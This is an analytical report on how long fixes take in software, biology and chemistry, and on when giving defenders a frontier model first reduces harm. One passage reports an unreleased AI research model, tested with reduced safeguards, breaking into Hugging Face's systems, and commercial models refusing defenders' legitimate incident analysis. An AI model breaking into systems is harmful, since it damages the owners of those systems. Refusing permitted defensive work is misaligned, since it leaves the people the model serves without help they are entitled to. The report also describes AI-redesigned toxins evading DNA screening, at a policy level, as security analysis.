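Accounts differ on whether the government tried to slow the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology,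 contrary to reports" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it commits the companies to restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods, and adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the secrecy but opposes slowing the research. She wants discoverers to disclose carefully, particularly where defenders need time to respond. She argues that no one can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of laboratories, so holding back legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from finding the same thing. She also argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less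 research would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in this conclusion.

Goldwasser's case for continuing the research is persuasive, because early warning is most valuable when repair is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and VandeHei reports that the findings prompted the NSA to issue its warning sooner than even the companies had anticipated. But slow repair also makes theft more damaging. A stolen browser exploit may be usable for a few weeks, while a stolen attack on RSA could be usable for years. The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a software flaw would be far too short for such an attack. A company can follow Goldwasser's advice without sharing the method or the model that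 found it.

The secrecy is incomplete. Rival researchers learned from the announcement that there is something to find, and Prince's advice gave them a good idea of where to look. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because few organisations would replace working systems in a hurry without being told why.

### Factories, hospitals and processors

Ordinary bugs can also take a long time to fix if they are in equipment that is hard to switch off. Factories, power stations and waterworks run on industrial control systems, and their operators usually wait for a planned shutdown to install updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, followed more than 100,000 such devices that were visible on the internet. Operators updated fewer than 30% of them to a repaired version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure.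 By comparison, in Qualys's data on ordinary business systems, organisations had fixed 65% of instances within four weeks. Owners who leave devices visible on the internet may be careless, so the figure could understate how quickly industry as a whole installs repairs.

Often there is no patch to install. The security company SynSaber counted 926 newly reported flaws in industrial products in the second half of 2022, and the manufacturers offered no patch or other remedy for 35% of them. Operators can still reduce the danger by disconnecting a machine from the internet, which they can do in an afternoon if nobody needs remote access to it.

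Updating a medical device can also hurt the patient. In August 2016 a security firm and an investor betting against St Jude Medical's shares publicised flaws in the company's pacemakers. A year later the FDA approved a fix for about 465,000 devices in the United States. The update took around three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic, and there was a very small chance that the pacemaker would stop working. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so some doctors and patients could reasonably decide against the update.

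The FBI warned in September 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, sometimes long after the manufacturer stops supporting its software. It cited research that found known critical flaws in 53% of the connected devices in hospitals. A hospital with an unsupported scanner may have to choose between running it with known flaws and buying an expensive replacement.

Some processor flaws are in the chip itself. On 1 June 2017, Google's researchers told Intel about the Spectre flaws, which let one program infer another's secrets from the way a processor guesses at its next task. Companies kept the flaws secret for 216 days, more than twice the usual limit, while they worked on software that would make the chips safer. Amazon and Google had protected most of their cloud computers by the time the news came out. Intel's first updates made some machines restart unexpectedly,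 and on 22 January 2018 it told customers to stop installing them. It later decided not to issue updates for some older processors at all. Users of the same design therefore waited anywhere from no time at all, for a customer of a large cloud company, to the remaining life of an old laptop.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some weaknesses in biology can be patched almost like software. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. AI tools for designing proteins threaten this check, because they can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays the same.

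Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well DNA screening programs detect AI-generated variants of proteins of concern in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science*. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. One program missed more than three quarters of the variants.

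The researchers then followed coordinated disclosure: before publishing, they helped the makers of the programs write a fix, which took about ten months. With the fix, the programs caught an average of 72% of all the variants, and 97% of those that the researchers' computer predictions rated most likely to work. The researchers also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper and asked a non-profit organisation to decide who may see it.

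Nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been toxic, since a protein with the right predicted shape may do nothing. The fix also works only at companies that screen. Members of the industry's main screening group estimate that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. Screening has been voluntary in most countries, so a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it.

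Ten months is slow for a software patch but very fast for a biological countermeasure. The repair was quick because a handful of firms maintained the screening programs and could update them without a clinical trial. An antitoxin against the same redesigned proteins would have needed years of testing, as raxibacumab did, and doctors would have had to know which protein to expect.

### Vaccines that exist before the attack

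The United States could respond to smallpox, one of the worst diseases an attacker could release, faster than companies typically patch their computers. The country has enough smallpox vaccine for everyone who lives there, and the vaccine can prevent illness, or make it milder, in people who receive it within about three days of exposure. When a traveller brought smallpox to New York in 1947, the city's health department counted more than six million vaccinations in about a month. Twelve people caught the disease, and two of them died.

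A modern campaign might go more slowly, because fewer people would trust it and the older vaccine can inflame the heart. The stockpile would also be less useful if an attacker had altered the virus to resist the vaccine. Most other countries have far less vaccine, and the World Health Organization's emergency reserve holds only tens of millions of doses. Remediation time for smallpox therefore depends on where the victims live, as it did for mpox, when the DRC waited for a vaccine that Americans could already get.

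Even a routine update to an existing vaccine takes months. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter's influenza vaccine each February, and the first doses are usually ready by September. Updates to COVID-19 vaccines have been faster. On 30 June 2022 the FDA advised manufacturers to add a component against the newest Omicron variants, and it authorised the updated vaccines 62 days later. The agency relied on animal tests of the new version and on human trials of a similar one.

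By May 2023, however, only about 17% of Americans had received a dose of the updated vaccine, so the full remediation time was much longer than the 62 days.

### Packaging rules and control lists for chemicals

Governments can sometimes block the route by which a poison reaches people much faster than scientists can improve an antidote. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. The first deaths came on 29 September. Within a week the manufacturer had recalled about 31 million bottles, and on 5 November the FDA published rules requiring tamper-resistant packaging. The rules made such attacks harder but did not end them, and another woman died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule in 1986. The company then stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

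International rules take longer, because many governments have to agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. The agents behind the Salisbury poisoning of 4 March 2018 were not listed. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents. Member states adopted that proposal and a Russian one on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997.

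The Salisbury attack was illegal despite the delay, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Listing gives inspectors and customs officers a clearer basis for acting before an attack, which helps against factories and traders but probably does little against a state that makes a few grams in secret.

The new entries mostly describe families of compounds with a common structure, as the older entry for sarin and its relatives does. If the treaty listed compounds one at a time, a chemist could change a few atoms to make an unlisted one, and the members would need another two years to add it. An entry for a family covers thousands of variants, including ones that nobody has made. This is especially useful if AI can propose new variants faster than the members can list them.

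But controls on a whole family of chemicals don't cover chemicals outside it that have similar effects. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new lists took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The treaty's inspectors found that it was structurally similar to the newly listed agents but was not on the lists. Drug control has had the same problem. China placed all fentanyl-like drugs under control as a class in May 2019, and direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. Traffickers turned to Mexican laboratories that made fentanyl from Chinese ingredients, and some sellers moved to nitazenes, a different family of opioids.

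### Measuring a weakness and its owner

A useful estimate of remediation time depends on the particular weakness and who has to fix it. The developer of a model that finds software flaws would need to know whether it finds them in browsers, which update themselves, or in the controllers of water pumps, whose operators may wait until the next shutdown to update them. For a model that redesigns toxins, the estimate depends on whether an attacker would have to order DNA from a company that has installed the new screening patch. Two models with the same score on a general cybersecurity or biology test could differ greatly in how long the harm they enable would last.

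This takes more work than giving each field a single number, and the data are often poor. The figures for industrial devices, for example, are nearly ten years old. Overlapping skills also limit how finely a developer can act on such estimates. A model that is good at finding flaws in browsers will probably find some in pump controllers too. The developer of a hosted model can at least try to block one kind of request and allow another, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing with attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce that distinction, so it has to plan for the slowest repair among the weaknesses the model can exploit.

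## The three domains compared by speed of harm and speed of repair

How much a fix helps depends on how fast the harm spreads. A one-month repair is quick if thieves break into one company a week, but far too slow if an attack reaches every vulnerable machine in a morning. Some software attacks have spread even faster, although a patch already existed.

### Worms that spread after the patch was ready

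A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A security researcher had found the flaw the previous July and Microsoft had released a patch, so owners had about six months to install it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

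*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected computer would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm slowed down because its copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread, and because they kept contacting computers that already had it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then Slammer had infected almost every computer it could. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights.

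WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, locked people's files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows that hackers had stolen from the NSA and published that April. Microsoft had released a patch for current versions of Windows in March. Nine years later, Moody's measured a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are using. At that pace, a typical organisation would have installed Microsoft's patch about a month after WannaCry struck.

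The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined its effect on England's National Health Service (NHS). In March and April, the NHS's technology body had told hospitals to patch their machines. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The worm stopped locking machines on the evening of the attack because a researcher activated a kill switch in its code. Without that luck, the damage would have continued while hospitals patched.

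NotPetya followed on 27 June. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence hid it in updates to a tax program that most Ukrainian businesses used. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya (2017)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with a tool that retrieves passwords from a computer's memory, so once it was inside a network, it could use those passwords to enter machines that had the patch. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose most of them. Formulas that treat each patched machine as safe, such as Landolt and colleagues' formula, underestimate the damage from an attack like this.

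Attackers may now need less time than they did in 2017. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how a model that anyone can download turned Firefox repairs into working exploits. Mozilla had published the repaired code but had not yet sent the update to users.

### Restoring what an attack destroyed

The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computer network to NotPetya within minutes, and 17 of its 76 ports stopped working. Staff restored the network by rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Maersk's chairman put the cost at $250–300 million, and the White House assessed the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

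Maersk needed luck to recover from NotPetya. About 150 servers held the records of who could use which systems, and if one failed, it was meant to be restored from the others. NotPetya wiped every server that was connected. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline, and employees carried it to Britain by way of Nigeria.

Ransomware groups have since learned to make recovery harder. Kutscher reports that in 2025 they routinely attacked backups and the systems that control access, leaving victims to pay the ransom or rebuild. Restoring files also doesn't help a firm whose secrets a rival has already read. But a well-prepared organisation can usually recover most of what a software attack destroys, whereas no vaccine or antidote can bring back someone who has died.

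### The three domains side by side

No cell in the table describes a whole domain, because the patching figures cover particular groups of flaws and customers, and most of the vaccine figures come from one pandemic.

| Measure | Software | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first fix | About two weeks for serious open-source flaws that got a patch, though 88% of all reported findings had none by November 2026 | 326 days for a COVID-19 vaccine; none for HIV after more than 40 years | Minutes where a known antidote is at hand; decades for a better one |
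| Time to wide coverage | Four weeks to close 65% of openings that attackers were known to use | About 660 days for half the world to get one COVID-19 dose | No good figure; over 90% of Americans live within an hour of a nerve-agent antidote store |
| Unremediated tail | About 9% of those openings | No good figure across diseases; over a fifth of people with HIV lacked treatment in 2024 | No good figure |
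| Speed of harm | Ten minutes for the fastest worm; weeks or months for many break-ins | Ebola cases doubled every 16 to 30 days in 2014 | Minutes for an inhaled nerve agent; hours through the skin |
| Ceiling on harm from one event | No good figure; NotPetya cost about $10 billion | No good figure; COVID-19 killed millions | No good figure, but the amount released sets a limit; sarin killed 14 people in Tokyo |
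| How far losses can be made good | Mostly, if backups survive; not for stolen secrets | Many patients recover; deaths are permanent | Many patients recover and crews can clean sites; deaths are permanent |

Software has the fastest repairs and the fastest attacks. No plausible improvement in patching would have stopped the Slammer worm once it was spreading, so the patch had to be in place before the attack. Antidotes also have to be in place beforehand, while people usually have more time to respond to a contagious disease.

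The last row is the strongest reason to treat biology and chemistry differently from software. The distinction isn't absolute, since a software attack on a hospital can also kill. Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths WannaCry caused, if any.

### Three loss curves

A loss curve shows how total harm grows over time without a fix. Its shape determines how much harm an earlier fix would prevent.

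The harm from continuing break-ins grows at a roughly steady rate. If criminals use a flaw to rob ten firms a week, they will have robbed 100 after ten weeks and 200 after twenty, so each week of delay adds the same amount of harm.

Cases of a contagious disease grow exponentially, at least early on, because each patient infects others. They multiply by the same factor each week, so the later weeks of a delay add far more cases than the early ones.

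A chemical release produces a *one-off* curve, which rises steeply and levels off within hours. If somebody attacks once a month, the total harm climbs in steps, and over several years its curve looks much like the steady curve.

Suppose a fix that stops all further harm arrives on day 326 but could have arrived 30 days sooner. The earlier fix would have prevented about 9% of the harm on the steady curve, and half of it on an exponential curve that doubles every 30 days. It would have prevented none of the harm from a single chemical release on day 1.

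The curves don't match the three domains exactly. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an anthrax attack produces a one-off curve stretched over days or weeks. A worm's curve is exponential for a few minutes and then flat. Even ordinary break-ins may speed up as news of a flaw spreads. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this by having new attackers arrive at each unpatched flaw faster when more are already active, so the total harm accelerates even though each attacker works at a constant rate. The paper concludes that defenders' AI has to improve both the discovery and the patching of flaws enough to outpace the growth in attackers.

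A patch may not end the harm, either, because it closes the opening but does not remove an intruder who has already come through. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and spies for a median of 122. One family of malicious software stayed on network equipment for nearly 400 days and often survived the usual clean-up. A spy who remains that long can keep copying documents well after the organisation has installed the patch.

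### Cases that double every 30 days

If cases double every *T* days, then after *t* days there are 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> times as many as at the start. With a doubling time of 30 days, cases grow about 10-fold in 100 days, the 100 Days Mission's target, and about 1,900-fold in 326 days, the wait for a COVID-19 vaccine. An outbreak of 100 cases would reach roughly 1,000 after 100 days and 190,000 after 326 days.

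Thirty days is a realistic doubling time. *The Ebola epidemic is ongoing in West Africa* cites estimates by a World Health Organization team of 30.2 days for Sierra Leone in 2014, 23.6 for Liberia and 15.7 for Guinea. Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over a long wait. At Guinea's rate, 100 cases would become about 178 million in 326 days, more than ten times Guinea's population.

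That result is impossible because the arithmetic holds only while most people are still uninfected and nobody changes their behaviour. As more people catch a disease and become immune or die, each new patient meets fewer people who can still catch it, and growth slows.

Behaviour usually changes well before then. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the virus, or 1.4 million cases after allowing for those that went unreported. The model had been within 9% of the reported numbers two weeks ahead. But the two countries reported only about 24,800 cases in the whole epidemic, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*.

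No licensed vaccine existed at the time. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), from the US public-health agency where Meltzer worked, credits new treatment units, home-care kits, education and changes in behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues had expected such measures to work, and wrote in September 2014 that they made the higher projections very unlikely. In their model, the epidemic would shrink once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect others. Starting that effort 30 days later roughly tripled the model's peak, from 1,335 new cases a day to 4,178.

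How long a vaccine takes is therefore a poor guide to how long an epidemic will last if people can stop the infection from spreading in other ways. Isolation worked against Ebola partly because patients spread it mainly once they are visibly ill. It works less well against diseases like COVID-19, which people can spread before they have symptoms.

The growth rate also depends on the size of the area measured. *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* found that cases grew exponentially across the region but more slowly within individual districts. The virus kept reaching new districts, and the many slower local epidemics added up to an exponential curve. *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics* found a similar pattern for Liberia. In that model, one introduction of the virus caused a short exponential rise followed by linear growth, and the researchers used three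 separate introductions to reproduce Liberia's longer rise. A planner who applies one doubling time to a whole country for a year will probably overestimate the number of cases.

### Evidence from natural outbreaks and ordinary crime

Most of these figures come from events that nobody designed to maximize harm. The vaccine times come from natural outbreaks, and most break-ins are carried out by criminals who want money or spies who want to stay hidden. There have been only a few chemical weapons attacks to study, and an unusually well-placed hospital treated the victims in Salisbury.

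A deliberate campaign could be worse than these figures. Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that chose its targets, and WannaCry contained an off switch, so neither worm shows what a careful attacker could do. An attacker might also strike repeatedly or in several places. If the model of Liberia's epidemic is right, cases of a disease released in several places might grow exponentially for longer than in a natural outbreak with a single origin, though the model was not built to study attacks.

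The figures could also overstate the danger. Attackers may fail to make or spread what they intended, and the loss curves leave out how often that happens. Governments might move faster after an obvious attack than in a natural outbreak, for example by accepting less evidence from vaccine trials. The figures also provide little evidence about attackers who use AI. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of the intrusions it saw in 2025 to ordinary human and technical failures.

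Harm in one domain can also slow repair in another. The NotPetya cyberattack cost the drug company Merck $870 million and disrupted its vaccine production. A similar attack during an epidemic could delay doses, and the vaccine times in the table don't include such a delay.

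## When giving defenders a model first reduces harm

A developer can choose who gets a new model first, even though it can't make hospitals install patches faster or hurry a vaccine trial. In a defender-first release, selected defenders get the model before everyone else and use it to find and repair weaknesses. The head start reduces harm only if the repairs are in place by the time attackers have an equally capable model. Economists studied a smaller version of this problem almost twenty years ago, when they asked how long the finder of a software flaw should keep it secret.

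### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator, acting in the public interest, who sets a date for publishing a flaw, and a software vendor that then decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no protection. If the coordinator never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack.

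The best deadline therefore lies in between. Suppose a vendor could finish a patch in 40 days but would take 150 without any pressure. A 40-day deadline would spare users 110 days in which an attacker might find the flaw independently. A 10-day deadline would reveal the flaw to every attacker 30 days before the patch was ready.

In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) added users who may not bother to install an update and an attacker who has to spend money looking for flaws. In this model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if searching is cheap for the attacker, because attackers will then find flaws anyway and secrecy won't protect users. When searching is expensive, the update may alert attackers to a flaw they would never have found.

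AI is making software flaws easier to find. Defenders therefore gain little from controlling when a flaw is disclosed, since attackers can find it with the same tools. A developer might still give defenders a head start by controlling access to the tools. If the head start has a fixed end date, it also works like a disclosure deadline, because the chosen defenders have a reason to hurry. But it puts no direct pressure on the many organisations that never received the model and still have to install the patches.

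### A weekly race between attacker and defender

Landolt and colleagues modeled this idea as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks, from 0 to 48, only the defender will have its new model. Zero weeks means public release, and anything longer is a defender-first window. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

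The defender and the attacker then race over one or more flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance that the step succeeds. An attacker with a working exploit can attack every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.

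To find the best window, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week, calculating each side's best moves at every point. They then compare the possible windows, subtracting a penalty for each week the lab holds the model back.

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each step, at the success rates Landolt and colleagues use, gives the following averages for a single flaw, leaving out the route through a published patch.

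| Who has which model | Average time to a working exploit | Average time to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both the attacker and the defender, but the attacker gains more and overtakes the defender. Giving only the defender access to Mythos Preview puts the defender ahead again.

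The full game has the same pattern. When both sides have the same model, the paper's measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's losses hardly change, falling from 13.79 to 13.22 units (one unit is the damage a single attack does when nobody has installed the patch), because patches also arrive sooner. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster and neither gets ahead. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has to stay with Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and losses fall to 9.47 units, about 28% less than when both have Mythos Preview. An embargo doesn't achieve this, because it also keeps the better model from the defender.

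For Mythos Preview, the best window comes out at 24 weeks, or 168 days, with an attack frequency of 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but these can't fully explain it, because the defender has the same steps with GPT-4o and still finishes first on average. The attacker overtakes the defender with Mythos Preview because, by their estimates, the weekly chance of building an exploit is more than six times as high as with GPT-4o, while the chances of writing and testing a patch are only about three times as high. If a future model improved patch testing more than exploit building, equal access might help the defender. Their sensitivity analysis supports this, since the rates for testing and writing patches affect the defender's losses more than any others.

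### How far to trust the 168 days

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 published test results and had it estimate how often each step would succeed, in five expert roles that included a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They then re-solved the game 150 times for each new model, drawing the rates at random from the range of these estimates. A defender-first window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but one model playing all five roles may well repeat the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

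The installation rate comes from the security company Edgescan, which reported a mean time to remediate of about 63 days. Landolt and colleagues treat these nine weeks as the time until everyone has the patch, so another 11% of users install it each week. But if users install a patch at a steady pace over nine weeks, the average user waits only about half that time. A mean of 63 days would therefore imply about eighteen weeks to full coverage.

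Assuming full coverage is itself too optimistic, and a longer window doesn't protect systems that never get the patch, such as the 9% tail in the Qualys data. Faster installation also discourages attackers from reverse-engineering patches to build exploits. In the game, they stop doing this once about 45% of users install the patch each week, because few vulnerable users remain by the time an exploit is ready.

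The case for a defender-first window is stronger than the case for making it 168 days (24 weeks). The best window is 24 weeks when the two sides compete over two flaws but 12 weeks when they compete over one, and real defenders face thousands. The best length also depends on how much loss each week of delay causes, and there are no public data on this. Landolt and colleagues set the loss at 0.05 units a week, chosen from the range of values for which the best window is neither zero nor as long as possible. They say the result identifies a strategy and not a precise duration.

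Some of their simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Others make the threat look worse, since the attacker cares only about doing damage, not the cost. The most important simplification for a release decision is that the attacker stays one model behind until the lab releases the new one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A 168-day window is longer than that, and during it an attacker may get an equally good model from another source.

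### Who can get a substitute

Daniel Commey argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute for it. An attacker such as an intelligence agency might steal the weights, distil the model from its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a small hospital can do few of these things.

In Commey's model, each group that lacks a substitute has its own fixed chance of finding one each month. Suppose an intelligence agency takes three months on average to find one and a hospital takes eighteen. After a year of withholding, the agency has only a 2% chance of still lacking a substitute, but the hospital has a 51% chance, so the restriction has mostly delayed the hospital.

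The result reverses if defenders, rather than attackers, have good substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need eight months on average to obtain a substitute and a sophisticated adversary needs five years, so public release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defenders after a year. Petty criminals also tend to have few substitutes, so withholding a model does hold them back. A developer therefore has to identify which attackers it is worried about before it can judge whether withholding a model gives defenders more time.

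An incident in July 2026 showed how restrictions can hold defenders back. An AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own computers. OpenAI later found that the main cause of the break-in was one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. This is one case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to work around them.

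Commey compares four policies. A developer can keep access controlled indefinitely, give selected defenders the model before publishing its weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Users can remove safeguards from published weights, but Commey counts the safeguards as useful because they may deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

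Commey ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as how fast defenders deploy fixes and how much casual misuse a public release would cause. Immediate release of safeguarded weights was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose to search, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded weights.

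Controlled access came out ahead in only 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. Of its 642 wins, 118 were close to ties. Commey's inputs are illustrative, and the analyst has to supply the figure for the harm a catastrophe would do, so the results can't show that open release would be safe for a model that helps people start a pandemic.

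The four policies also don't include what Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic gave defenders an early model and later offered the public a hosted version with filters. A developer that does this can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model after the window ends, which it cannot do under Commey's defender-first policy.

Developers may also choose a window of the wrong length because they don't bear all the consequences. Landolt and colleagues worry that a lab will release too early, because it loses revenue each week it waits, while other people get most of the security benefit. Commey points out that a lab can also earn money from restricted access, so it may keep a model closed for longer than the public interest requires. A developer that cites security as its reason for a window should therefore be willing to say what it expects defenders to finish in that time.

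### How far open models lag behind

Published weights are the easiest substitute to track. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In its tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

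Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the gap at six to seven months, using a later version of GLM and a different index. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that AISI's July estimate had broadly held. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, from June.

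Some commentators think this settles the matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, as a sign that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious users. That is a good argument against relying on permanent restriction, but a window can still help because defenders can install a lot of patches in five months.

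The lag also doesn't show exactly how soon an attacker gets a substitute. A spy who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. A small criminal group may be unable to run an open model that it can legally download, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family. Cheap hosting can remove this obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

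A substitute may also be adequate for one task but not another. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked nearly equal to Mythos Preview on older tests, partly because both scored close to the maximum. Harder tests showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. An attacker with GPT-5.5 might have found many of the same flaws but struggled to exploit them.

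### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window does its job, meaning that defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window. A rate is one divided by the average time, so if deployment takes four months on average, μ is 0.25 a month. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

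A long window can still be nearly worthless. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then has about an 11% chance of success, and making it endless would barely raise that chance.

To illustrate the formula, the table below applies it to three of the fixes discussed earlier. The results are not forecasts. In this example, the window lasts six months, and attackers take 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag.

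| Fix | Time to deploy | Chance of success with a six-month window | Chance with an endless window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Median of 87 days | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vaccine as fast as the first for COVID-19 | Mean of 326 days | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Slow vaccine or drug programme | Mean of ten years | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Because 87 days is the median deployment time, the rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 87 days. If the lag is four months instead of 5.5, the figure is 0.47 for the patch and 0.24 for the fast vaccine. If the lag is seven months, the figures are 0.57 and 0.30. The figure for the ten-year programme stays at about 0.03 in both cases.

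Lengthening the window helps less than speeding up the repair. If the developer doubled the window to a year, the chance for the patch would rise only from 0.53 to 0.57, because attackers would probably have a substitute by then. If defenders halved the median patching time, it would rise to 0.71. This is also a reason against a very long window for Mythos Preview. If attackers took an average of 5.5 months to find a substitute, there would be a 63% chance that they had one by the end of Landolt and colleagues' 168 days.

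The formula overstates the chance that a vaccine will be ready in time. It assumes that a fix has the same chance of arriving in any month, so a vaccine that takes 326 days on average has a 43% chance of being ready within six months. But a vaccine programme can't produce a finished vaccine in its first months. If the patch took exactly 87 days and the vaccine exactly 326, the chance of success with a six-month window would be 0.59 for the patch and zero for the vaccine. The 326 days also end at the first authorisation, long before most people had received a dose.

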